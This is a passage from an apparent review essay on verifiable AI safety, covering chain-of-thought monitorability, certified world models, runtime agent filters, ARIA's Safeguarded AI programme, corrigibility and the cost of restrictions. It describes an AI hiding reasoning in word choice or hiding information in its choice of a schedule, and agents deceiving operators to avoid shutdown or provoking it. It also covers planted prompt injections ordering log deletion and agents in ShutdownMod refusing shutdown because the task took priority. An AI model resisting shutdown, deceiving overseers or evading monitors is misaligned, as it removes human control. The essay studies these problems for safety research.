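This limits how much a model can work out without writing it down, but the text can still misrepresent the model's reasoning. A model could in principle hide intermediate results in its choice of words. Some harmful decisions also take very little computation. A model may need pages of reasoning to work out how to break into a well-protected server, but it may need none to decide to leave a known bug in a program.

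The limit is also loosening. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

To keep hard reasoning in text, developers would have to give up some architectural changes that make models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some of these changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. One example is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping 100 layers five times would allow 500 rounds of hidden computation instead of 100. Developers could avoid loops,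 but their models would be weaker for their size.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, is harder to give up. OpenAI found that models that predict text better after this stage also reason better without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. If the link holds, a developer who wanted to cap hidden reasoning would at some point have to stop improving pretraining, or find improvements that don't have this effect.

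Developers can also train models to write more useful reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's final output. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. The method doesn't reward a model for satisfying a monitor, so it puts less pressure on the model to learn to fool one. But it doesn't limit what the model can compute without writing, so a monitor could still miss a plan the model doesn't write down.

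## Safety claims relative to a specified world model

A developer who can't rely on reading an AI system's reasoning could instead require the system to submit a complete plan before it acts, then predict the plan's effects. Checking a plan for most harms requires a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of AI systems that each have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification sets out which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI's plan meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible, or it may give an upper limit on the probability of one.

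Suppose an AI designs controllers for a power grid, where a controller is a rule that picks an action for each situation. A gatekeeper, which is software between the AI and the grid, installs a controller only if it comes with a valid certificate. The AI has no other way to act on the grid. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to understand the AI, but here the certified theorem is about the grid as well as a program.

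Under the paper's definition, the specification should also reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Most of the dispute about the framework is over whether anyone can build such a world model.

### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table lists some of these options, with the paper's level numbers in brackets.

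| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics (4) |
| Specification | A text that an AI system interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (3) | A formal statement of everything people want in every context (7) |
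| Verifier | A standard set of tests (2) | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure (9) |

Level 5, the highest level for world models, uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A proof that a function sorts every list comes close to this level, since it assumes little about the world except that the hardware works. Developers can also mix levels, for instance by modelling a car's sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

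Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They expected AI to make such verifiers practical, and the enormous proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 support that expectation. Progress on the world model and the safety specification is harder to see. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car with models of other vehicles, pedestrians and weather, and a backup system that follows a smaller set of rules when observations no longer fit those models. Another is a medical adviser whose world model is of the human body. Engineers already build partial models for driving, but nobody has a model of the body that could support a proof about arbitrary treatments.

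### A worked certificate

Imagine a chemical reactor that is always in one of three states: normal, hot or damaged. Each hour it runs at half or full power, and it may become hot. If it is hot, the controller spends the next hour cooling it, after which it is either normal again or permanently damaged. Engineers don't know the exact probabilities, but they have estimated ranges from past data:

- A normal reactor becomes hot with probability *p*, which is 5–10% per hour at half power and 20–30% at full power.
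- A hot reactor suffers damage with probability *q*, which is 1–2%.

The specification allows at most a 1% probability of damage within four hours, starting from normal. The verifier works backwards from the end of the shift. Let *N*(*k*) and *H*(*k*) be the probabilities of damage within *k* hours, starting from normal and from hot:

```
N(0) = 0
H(0) = 0
N(k) = (1 - p) × N(k-1) + p × H(k-1)
H(k) = q + (1 - q) × N(k-1)
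```

A hot reactor is never safer than a normal one in this model, so the worst case has both *p* and *q* at the top of their ranges. At half power, that means 10% and 2%:

| Hours left | Worst case from normal | Worst case from hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.56% | 2.37% |

The 0.38%, for example, is 90% of 0.2% plus 10% of 2%. The four-hour figure is below 1%, so the verifier certifies the half-power controller. The certificate holds for any values within the ranges, even values that change from hour to hour.

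At full power the worst case is 1.49%, so the verifier rejects that controller. If the engineers had used the middle of each range, the result would have been 0.96%, and the verifier would have accepted the controller.

Suppose the coolant pump has worn out since the engineers collected their data, and the true value of *q* is 10%. The certified half-power controller then has up to a 2.8% chance of causing damage, five times the certified limit. The proof is correct, but it applies to a reactor with a better pump. The engineers could have allowed for wear by widening the range of *q* to 1–10%, but then the verifier would have rejected half power too.

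Omitting an event from the model is worse than giving *p* or *q* the wrong value, because adjusting those values can't add the event. In the model, a normal reactor never goes directly to damaged, so the model can't represent a power cut that always ruins the reactor. If such a power cut happened in 1% of hours, it would cause damage in about 3.9% of four-hour shifts.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the guarantee account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proven safe in the model over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99.6% for four steps and 37% for 1,000. Shorter plans, each with a new certificate, therefore have stronger individual guarantees, although the risks still add up over many plans. Someone also has to justify the value of *ε*,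 which is a claim about everything the model leaves out.

### Estimating the model from an agent's logs

The same calculation can work for software agents, as Baheri and Wei (2026) show in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They reduce an agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation for a change. An engineer lists every situation that each type of tool call could lead to, and the method uses logs to estimate a range for the probability of each one. If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some situation, the range includes every possible probability.

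A filter blocks enough actions to keep the worst-case probability of irreversible harm below a chosen limit. The agent can always halt and hand over to a person. The filter works with any language model, as do the earlier shields computed from finite models.

Baheri and Wei built filters from 4,000 recorded runs of a careful agent in a simulated file system. The agent had never done anything dangerous, so the logs contained no harm. A method that took the estimated probabilities as exact gave every unseen event a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of possible combinations of situation and action, and the adversary caused no harm.

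The filter was also tested on seven agents, six of which used small language models. Some runs included a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of an agent's runs ended in harm, compared with none of the 1,050 runs with it. One model's task completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter because, after the filter blocked an attempt to change permissions, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

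The ranges can make a filter stricter than necessary. In a separate test on a grid, where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, the filter's certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The filter blocked about half of the combinations of situation and action.

The guarantee also depends on the engineer, and it fails if their list of possible results leaves one out. It also assumes that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei derive how much the risk can grow when this assumption is violated. If hidden history can shift one percentage point of probability towards harm at each step, ten steps can raise the risk by up to ten percentage points.

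They tested the assumption by checking whether the next situation in the logs depended on earlier ones. They found no dependence with all the facts in place. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven cases. They stress that such a test can refute a model but never certify it, because it cannot detect dependence in situations that the logs don't contain.

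### Whether the difficulty has only moved

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, mainly objects that the framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The reactor example partly supports him, since the calculation is easy and the result depends on the estimate of *q*.

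The objection is more serious for biology and society. Engineers have good equations for heat and pressure, but nobody has a set of rules for working out how a new molecule will affect a body, or how a new product will affect an election. The fundamental laws of physics don't help much, because nobody can calculate a person's response to a drug from the behaviour of their particles. Dalrymple and colleagues list models derived from physics as one option, but accept that they would take an immense amount of computation.

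Hatfield-Dodds takes an example from a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. By his account, the paper proposes that DNA synthesis machines formally verify that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Effects on the outside world are hard to specify even in software. A developer can prove that a program sends only correctly formed requests. But to prove that no sequence of these requests triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, the developer would need a model of that server that includes the bug.

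### Replies and how far they reach

One reply is that a model can be right without being precise, as long as it over-approximates the world, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way. The model contains a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and a plan passes only if it is safe for every behaviour in the set.

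If a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop, and pedestrians in the world model can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the car is safe as long as everyone is at least 6 metres from the stretch of road it needs for stopping. The proof requires no theory of what pedestrians want. But a sprinter can run at 10 metres per second, and a model that allows for sprinters would require 20 metres. Widening the model this way keeps the guarantee sound, but the car would hardly move on a busy street.

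Nobody knows how to make this trade-off for persuasion. Suppose a verifier has to show that a chatbot's message will not manipulate its reader into giving away their savings. If the world model allows any reaction to any message, the verifier must reject every message, even "good morning". To accept harmless messages and reject dangerous ones, the verifier needs a world model that limits how people can respond to text. Those limits must hold for a lonely or exhausted reader, and against an AI that may understand persuasion better than any psychologist. Critics have asked for such an over-approximation of human psychology, but nobody has produced one. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of something very hard to specify.

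Another reply is to make safety claims only in narrow domains with good models, such as power grids and supply chains. An AI that schedules a grid doesn't have to talk to anyone, but it could still communicate through its choice of schedule. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits of hidden information to anyone who sees it. The gatekeeper could prevent this by accepting only the cheapest safe schedule, with a fixed rule for ties, so that the AI could only supply that schedule or fail to supply it.

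Engineers can also design a system so that its safety is easier to prove. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on an approved list. Checking a sequence would then mean comparing its text with the list, so the proof would no longer depend on a model of the human body. The machine would still need protection against tampering. Biologists would have to decide what goes on the list, and they could make mistakes. Scientists would have to wait for approval of anything new. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets, along with AI chips that have a remote off switch.

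These replies work for many machines, but accepting them means giving up much of what people use AI for. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer who has written down that *q* is at most 2% can inspect the pump and replace it when it wears. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust a figure like 0.56% more than they should.

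Their other argument is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a harmful plan has to succeed only once and the AI can adjust it along the way, whereas a proof of safety must cover everything that might happen. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, where nobody could read it.

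Hatfield-Dodds also objects that anyone who obtains a tool that recommends actions can write a short loop to carry them out, and that a gatekeeper protects only the systems whose owners install it. Better world models would not resolve this objection.

### World models written by AI

Building world models by hand is slow, so researchers want AI to write them. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, sets out a research agenda for this, using the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It has a language model and a verifier work together:

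1. When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, the language model proposes a specification for the task.
2. It writes a world model as a program in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance.
3. A verifier checks the program against the specification and reports any violations.
4. The language model revises the program, and the robot uses the result to plan.
5. The robot acts, collects new observations and repeats the process.

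The verifier can find where the program contradicts the specification, but it cannot detect that the program leaves out forklifts. Delgrange describes a robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and then finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. He proposes tracking how well the data cover each part of the model, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. Under a related method, safe policy improvement, an agent changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in every model that fits the data. According to Delgrange, this works in small settings but doesn't yet scale to general ones.

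Engineers can validate a model by comparing its predictions with new observations, but this is slow when the relevant events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is at most 2%, the reactor's engineers would need to observe about 150 hot hours without damage. At half power, that would take roughly two to four months of continuous running. They also can't learn much about a worn pump from data on a new one.

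Validation is harder still if the AI whose plan is being checked also writes the world model. It could leave out the effect that makes the plan harmful, just as an AI that writes its own software specification can leave out a requirement. A separate system could write the world model, but people would still need to audit it or test it against reality. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether an AI-generated collection of models gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. This could reveal that the AI has ignored established science, but it would not reveal an effect that is missing from both the AI's models and the literature.

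A monitor can catch some errors in the world model after deployment by comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions. If the two diverge, it switches to a simple backup controller. In the reactor, a monitor could detect that cooling takes longer than it used to. It would not help if a power cut ruined the reactor before the backup could respond.

### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such systems in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

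Nine teams across the UK were to begin work in April 2025 on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Seven months later, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of these abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million into software tools for modelling and verification.

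ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme page, explains that the physical applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA considers refuted. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director when he became an adviser, writes in the new thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

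ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, describes a plan for eight-week sprints in which an independent team attacks whatever the researchers produce.

There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme built verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But this result concerns security, and proving that the helicopter would fly safely through a storm would also require a model of the wind.

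ARIA attributes its change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure of world models. But the change fits what the critics would have predicted, because accurate models are easiest to get for software. The programme still funds work on harder cases. ARIA lists more than 20 theory projects, some now closed, whose shared goal is a set of languages that can soundly over-approximate many kinds of system. For subjects such as epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

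The physical projects from the first round were allowed to finish. For one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chains. Another deals with the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that will join Britain's power grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method for training AI to coordinate large numbers of these devices, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by limiting the power their processors use. Neither result is a certificate for a controller. In early December 2026, ARIA's programme page presented no AI controller that was running a physical system and had a certified limit on its probability of failure. The programme ends in late 2027.

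## Narrow specifications of aligned behaviour

The strongest specification for a world model would formally state everything people want, but nobody has written it. Some researchers therefore aim for a much narrower specification, usually called corrigibility, under which an AI may have the wrong goals but must let people correct them. If researchers could state corrigibility precisely, a verifier could check for it, and people could fix other mistakes later.

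### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. They wanted a function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
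3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The agent can hide a fault, which lowers the chance to 10%, or misbehave openly, which raises it to 90%. Either action takes effort and reduces the task's value to 9. The table shows the agent's expected score for different shutdown rewards.

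| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the fault | Misbehave openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is low, the agent deceives people to stay on, and if it is high, the agent provokes them into switching it off. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives by making the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all five conditions.

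Soares and colleagues also rejected two simpler ideas. The first is to penalise deception, but the agent still gains from misleading people in ways that the designers' definition doesn't cover, so it has a reason to search for them. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a rational agent leaves its off switch working if it is uncertain whether disabling the switch would be good and treats the human's decision as evidence. Soares and colleagues had already described how such uncertainty can fail. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure how, might study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

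Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an even smaller target, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this avoids some of the usual reasons for an AI to seek power and can reveal dangerous abilities early. They also argue that they can overcome the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem for a similar design, in which the AI can reach its shutdown button only by breaking out of an inner sandbox. The theorem is that developers will never create a dangerous AI, but it assumes most of what people would want proved: that abilities grow gradually, that an AI able to escape the inner sandbox but not yet dangerous will immediately press the button, and that developers will then stop building stronger systems.

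### Whether fewer objectives make alignment tractable

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, offers a mathematical argument for small targets. It concerns *N* agents, some human and some AI, that have to agree on *M* objectives to within a tolerance *ε*. For some sets of objectives, any method of reaching agreement needs at least this many bits of communication, up to a constant factor:

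```
M × N² × log(1/ε)
```

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves this with an example. For each objective, every agent privately holds a number, and the agents have to agree on a scaled sum of all the numbers. This requires each pair of agents to exchange about log(1/*ε*) bits. Nothing they learn about one objective helps with the next, so the bits needed for each objective add up.

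Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should look for small sets that most people can accept. The bound gives only limited support for this, because it grows in proportion to the number of objectives, *M*. For two agents, a tolerance of 1% and a million objectives, it comes to tens of millions of bits, or a few megabytes. It becomes prohibitive only if *M* is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Human values are also less independent than the numbers in the proof. For example, someone who objects to lying to customers probably objects to lying to patients too.

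The number of possible situations is a more serious obstacle, because random samples seldom include the rare ones. Nayebi constructs cases in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states. Having few objectives doesn't solve this, because even a single objective, such as "keep the off switch working", may matter most in very rare situations. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

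### Five scores in order of priority

Nayebi also proposes a small set of values, in the same paper as the finite-horizon safety test described earlier. The setting is a version of the off-switch game. In each round, an assistant sends a message and makes one of three moves. It can shut itself off, act at once (which disables the off switch), or propose an action and wait for a human to either approve it or switch the assistant off.

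The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in the table are an example.

| Score | How the assistant earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting itself off | 0.7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as usable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 0.5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 0.4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a list of other goals stays as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 0.3 |
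| Task | Between −*B* and *B* | 0.1 |

Theorem 1 requires each weight to be larger than the next, along with three further conditions:

```
w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B × w5
w3 > w4/2 + B × w5
w4 > (2B / |c_min|) × w5
```

Here *c_min* is the mildest nonzero penalty the low-impact score can give. If *B* is 1 and *c_min* is −1, the example weights meet all three conditions, since 0.7 is more than 0.65, 0.4 is more than 0.25 and 0.3 is more than 0.2. If the mildest penalty were −0.01, the low-impact weight would have to be more than 200 times the task weight. The later version of the paper suggests rounding penalties up to avoid this.

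To see why deference wins, compare the worst possible result of waiting with the best possible result of not waiting:

```
waiting, worst case:       0.7 + 0 - 0.4 - 0.3 - 0.1 = -0.1
not waiting, best case:   -0.7 + 0 + 0.4 + 0   + 0.1 = -0.2
```

An assistant that waits for approval scores higher than one that acts without it, even if the first lies, causes the largest possible impact and fails at its task while the second does everything else perfectly. The highest-scoring assistant therefore always waits. Among assistants that wait, truthful ones score at least 0.7 and lying ones at most 0.4, so lying always lowers the score. Among those that wait and are truthful, assistants with no impact score at least 1.0 and those with impact score at most 0.9.

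The theorem is correct for this game, but part of the result is assumed in the game's rules. The assistant is automatically switched off if the human chooses "off", so the proof doesn't need to show that it would obey. The proof also assumes that the assistant can always send a truthful message that leads to no impact.

If several such messages are available, the assistant picks the one that leads to the best task score, given how the human is likely to respond. It could therefore choose true but one-sided facts to win approval. In the later version, Nayebi adds a penalty meant to discourage changing the chance of a shutdown. However, the penalty measures whether someone could still press the switch, so it doesn't discourage persuading people not to press it.

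Corrigibility also doesn't make an assistant beneficial. Nayebi gives the example of a human who approves everything. If every action does more harm than switching off would, a perfectly corrigible assistant will ask permission each time and then carry out the harmful action. Nayebi's proof of a benefit in the one-round game assumes a vigilant human, who switches the assistant off whenever the available information suggests that would be better.

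Nayebi presents the five scores as a way around another result in the paper, that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment. One reason for that result is that the environments include an action that overwrites the agent's rewards with higher ones. The design avoids this problem because no action in its game can overwrite the scores. Splitting the reward into five scores would not be enough on its own, since their weighted sum is still a single reward.

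### Small errors and repeated rounds

Developers would have to estimate the five scores from data, so Theorem 2 allows for errors. In the comparisons above, the better choice won by margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The theorem adds up the inverses of these margins to limit the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes impact:

```
(1/0.1 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.1) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)
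```

The planning error is how far the assistant's average total falls short of the best possible. Even with no planning error, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires a scoring error of at most about 0.0001. Better-spaced weights would allow a somewhat larger scoring error.

The paper's abstract describes the scoring error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. Suppose a learned score is exactly right except in one history in a million, where it is off by 1. Its mean-squared error is one millionth, but its largest error is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. An assistant that maximises the learned score may also choose actions that lead to the history where the score is wrong.

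Theorem 3 extends the game to many rounds, in which the assistant can also create further assistants that inherit its scores. A discount factor *γ* determines how much the future counts, so a reward *k* rounds ahead counts *γᵏ* times as much as one now. Each margin must exceed the most that the assistant could gain later by misbehaving now:

```
2 × B_max × γ / (1 - γ)
```

*B_max* is the largest possible size of one round's total. For the example weights it is 2, so they work only if *γ* is below about 0.024.

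According to Nayebi's proof, suitable weights exist for any *γ* below 1/3 when *c_min* is −1. The true limit is 1/11, because raising one weight requires raising others. If the required margin is *E*, the low-impact weight must exceed *E*. The truthfulness and switch weights must be even larger, and the first margin then requires a deference weight above 2*E*. *B_max* therefore exceeds 5*E*, which is possible only if *γ* is below 1/11. An assistant with a discount factor this low hardly plans ahead, since a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1% of one now.

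For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping (capping the size of rewards), but capping all rewards equally can't help when *γ* is 1/2 or more. If every round's total is capped at *R*, no margin can be larger than 2*R*, and the required margin for these values of *γ* is at least 2*R*.

Besides the problem in the proof, the scoring itself can favour evading shutdown. Suppose the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds, and an assistant that is off earns nothing for deference. The human would switch the assistant off if asked in the first round, but would approve everything later. If the assistant waits, it earns 0.7 for deference in the first round and nothing afterwards, because it has been switched off. If it acts without asking, it loses 0.7 in the first round but can earn 0.7 in each of the nine later rounds, for a discounted total of about 3.2. The penalties for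 interfering with the switch and causing impact come to at most 0.8, so if the task scores are equal, the assistant does better by evading shutdown and collecting rewards for deference later.

Even where suitable weights exist, the guarantee quickly becomes useless. The limit on the failure probability includes this factor for *T* rounds:

```
1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ... + 1/γ^(T-1)
```

For ten rounds and a *γ* of 0.3, it is about 72,600. With *γ* below 1/11, as the margins require, it is more than 2.5 billion. The theorem then rules out nothing unless the errors are smaller than one part in billions.

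Two other parts of the theorem are also weak. One gives an upper bound on the probability that a "control meter", which measures the loss of human control from 0 to 1, ever gets close to 1. After ten rounds without a failure, that bound is about 95%. The other guarantees a net benefit to humans if the errors are small enough, but only if the lowest expected task score *g* is at least *B*. No task score exceeds *B*, so *g* would have to equal *B*, which makes the permitted error zero.

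The February 2026 version leaves Theorem 3 and this condition unchanged. The original abstract called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility, while the later one calls it a formal solution within the off-switch game. The paper adds that the design isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

### An ideal maximiser and a trained network

The theorems concern an assistant that maximises the five scores, or comes close. Developers can train a network on the scores, but training doesn't guarantee that the network will maximise them. One network might learn to always wait for approval, and another to wait except when it has a tool that never appeared in training. Both would get the same scores during training.

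Theorem 2 accounts for this difference through the planning error, but someone has to establish how large that error is. The obvious way is to measure how often the assistant lies, causes impact or fails to wait, but that frequency is what the theorem was supposed to bound. A proof from the network's weights would avoid this circularity, but verifiers can't yet produce one for a large language model.

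In the original version of the paper, Nayebi suggests ways to estimate the scores for language models, such as using accuracy on factual questions for truthfulness and the probability of a stop token for deference. These are only proxies, since a model may answer factual questions correctly and still give a false account of which files it deleted. In the later version, Nayebi leaves the choice of methods to future research.

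Deference doesn't need a proof about the network, because software outside it can hold back every action until a person approves it.

### Proving that an agent stops

Shutdown can work the same way. The following program runs an agent and checks for a stop signal, which stays on once an operator has sent it:

```
while true:
    if stop_requested():  break
    action = model(history)       # at most 60 seconds
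    if stop_requested():  break
    result = execute(action)      # at most 30 seconds
    history = history + result
```

Between two checks, the program either calls the model once or attempts one action. After the signal, it therefore starts at most one action and ends within about 60 seconds. The proof is short and doesn't depend on the model, which never receives the signal and so can't refuse it. The proof assumes that the operating system enforces the time limits and that no action can change this program or leave other processes running.

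The method that Moon and Varshney applied to PocketFlow suits such properties. They list tampering with monitoring systems and copying out a model's weights among the harms that require an action through the agent's interface, so a verified checker could also block both.

A stop mechanism must also work when part of it breaks. If an agent kept running after losing contact with its safety checker, a network fault could leave it unsupervised. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a gate that fails closed, meaning it refuses actions if the check fails. The solver Z3 proved this for a logical model of the gate. A second query confirmed that the model also includes a configuration that would let actions through, so the proof doesn't hold merely because the model leaves out that case.

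Kani, a verifier for Rust, then checked the shipped program's decision function for every possible input. It proved, for example, that after the gate's circuit breaker opens, the function refuses all requests until a waiting period has passed. Checking the shipped code avoids the risk that the model and the real code differ, but the proof covers only that function, not everything the agent might do around it.

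Other research tests whether models stop when they have a choice. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. The request carries a signature that the agent can check, so the agent can't justify continuing by doubting who sent it. The researchers tested seven models on software tasks and logs from real developers. One reason agents gave for not complying was that the task took priority.

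*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests signals that outsiders place in an agent's environment to halt it during an attack. The best method succeeded 98.1% of the time in one setup with Grok-4.3 and 82.8% in another with GPT-5.2. Such signals could help people who don't control the attacking agent and so can't block its actions directly. But they work only if the model responds to them, so they don't guarantee that the agent will stop.

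Software outside the model can enforce parts of all but the last of the five conditions:

| Condition | What outside software can enforce | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on request | The agent's program ends and starts no new actions | Effects of earlier actions, such as a message already sent |
| Doesn't prevent shutdown | The agent has no access to the switch or its code | A false report that reassures the operator |
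| Doesn't cause shutdown | The agent can't send the stop signal | Misbehaviour meant to provoke the operator |
| New agents obey too | Every process the agent starts has the same controls | A person whom the agent persuades to run a copy elsewhere |
| Otherwise does its task | Nothing in general | Deliberately poor work |

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, whereas these controls only take away some of its opportunities. They considered it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but can't, because a more intelligent agent might find a way that its designers had missed. Their objection is strongest where the control depends on a person, since an operator may never press a button that provably works if the agent reports that all is well.

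## What the restrictions cost and whether developers accept them

Software can hold back an agent's every action until a person approves it, but a company that wants an agent to process thousands of orders overnight won't run it that way. A restriction improves safety only if developers adopt it, and that depends partly on what they lose. There are four kinds of cost:

1. Engineering before deployment. Someone has to write the policy, the specification or the proof.
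2. Slower or dearer operation. Each use takes more time, computing power or human attention.
3. Lower task success. The system attempts the same tasks but fails at more of them, for example because a checker blocks a harmless action.
4. Tasks given up. The system can't attempt some tasks at all.

A developer pays for most of the engineering once, so a proof that costs $1 million adds one cent per run to a system that runs 100 million times. The other three costs continue as long as people use the system. The table shows the main cost of each restriction and what researchers have measured.

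| Restriction | Main cost | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capped running time | Long tasks given up | No figure |
| Actions checked against a policy | Lower task success | Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs |
| Typed agent programs | Lower task success | From 4 points better to 33 points worse, depending on the system and model |
| Outputs with proofs | Engineering | 20 person-years by hand for one small kernel, a few weeks with AI for 239 narrower proofs |
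| Networks trained for certification | Lower task success | 10 to 40 points of accuracy on small photographs |
| Networks with few connections | Dearer operation | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Plans checked against a world model | Tasks given up | No figure for tasks that lack a good model |
| Waiting for human approval | Slower operation | No figure |

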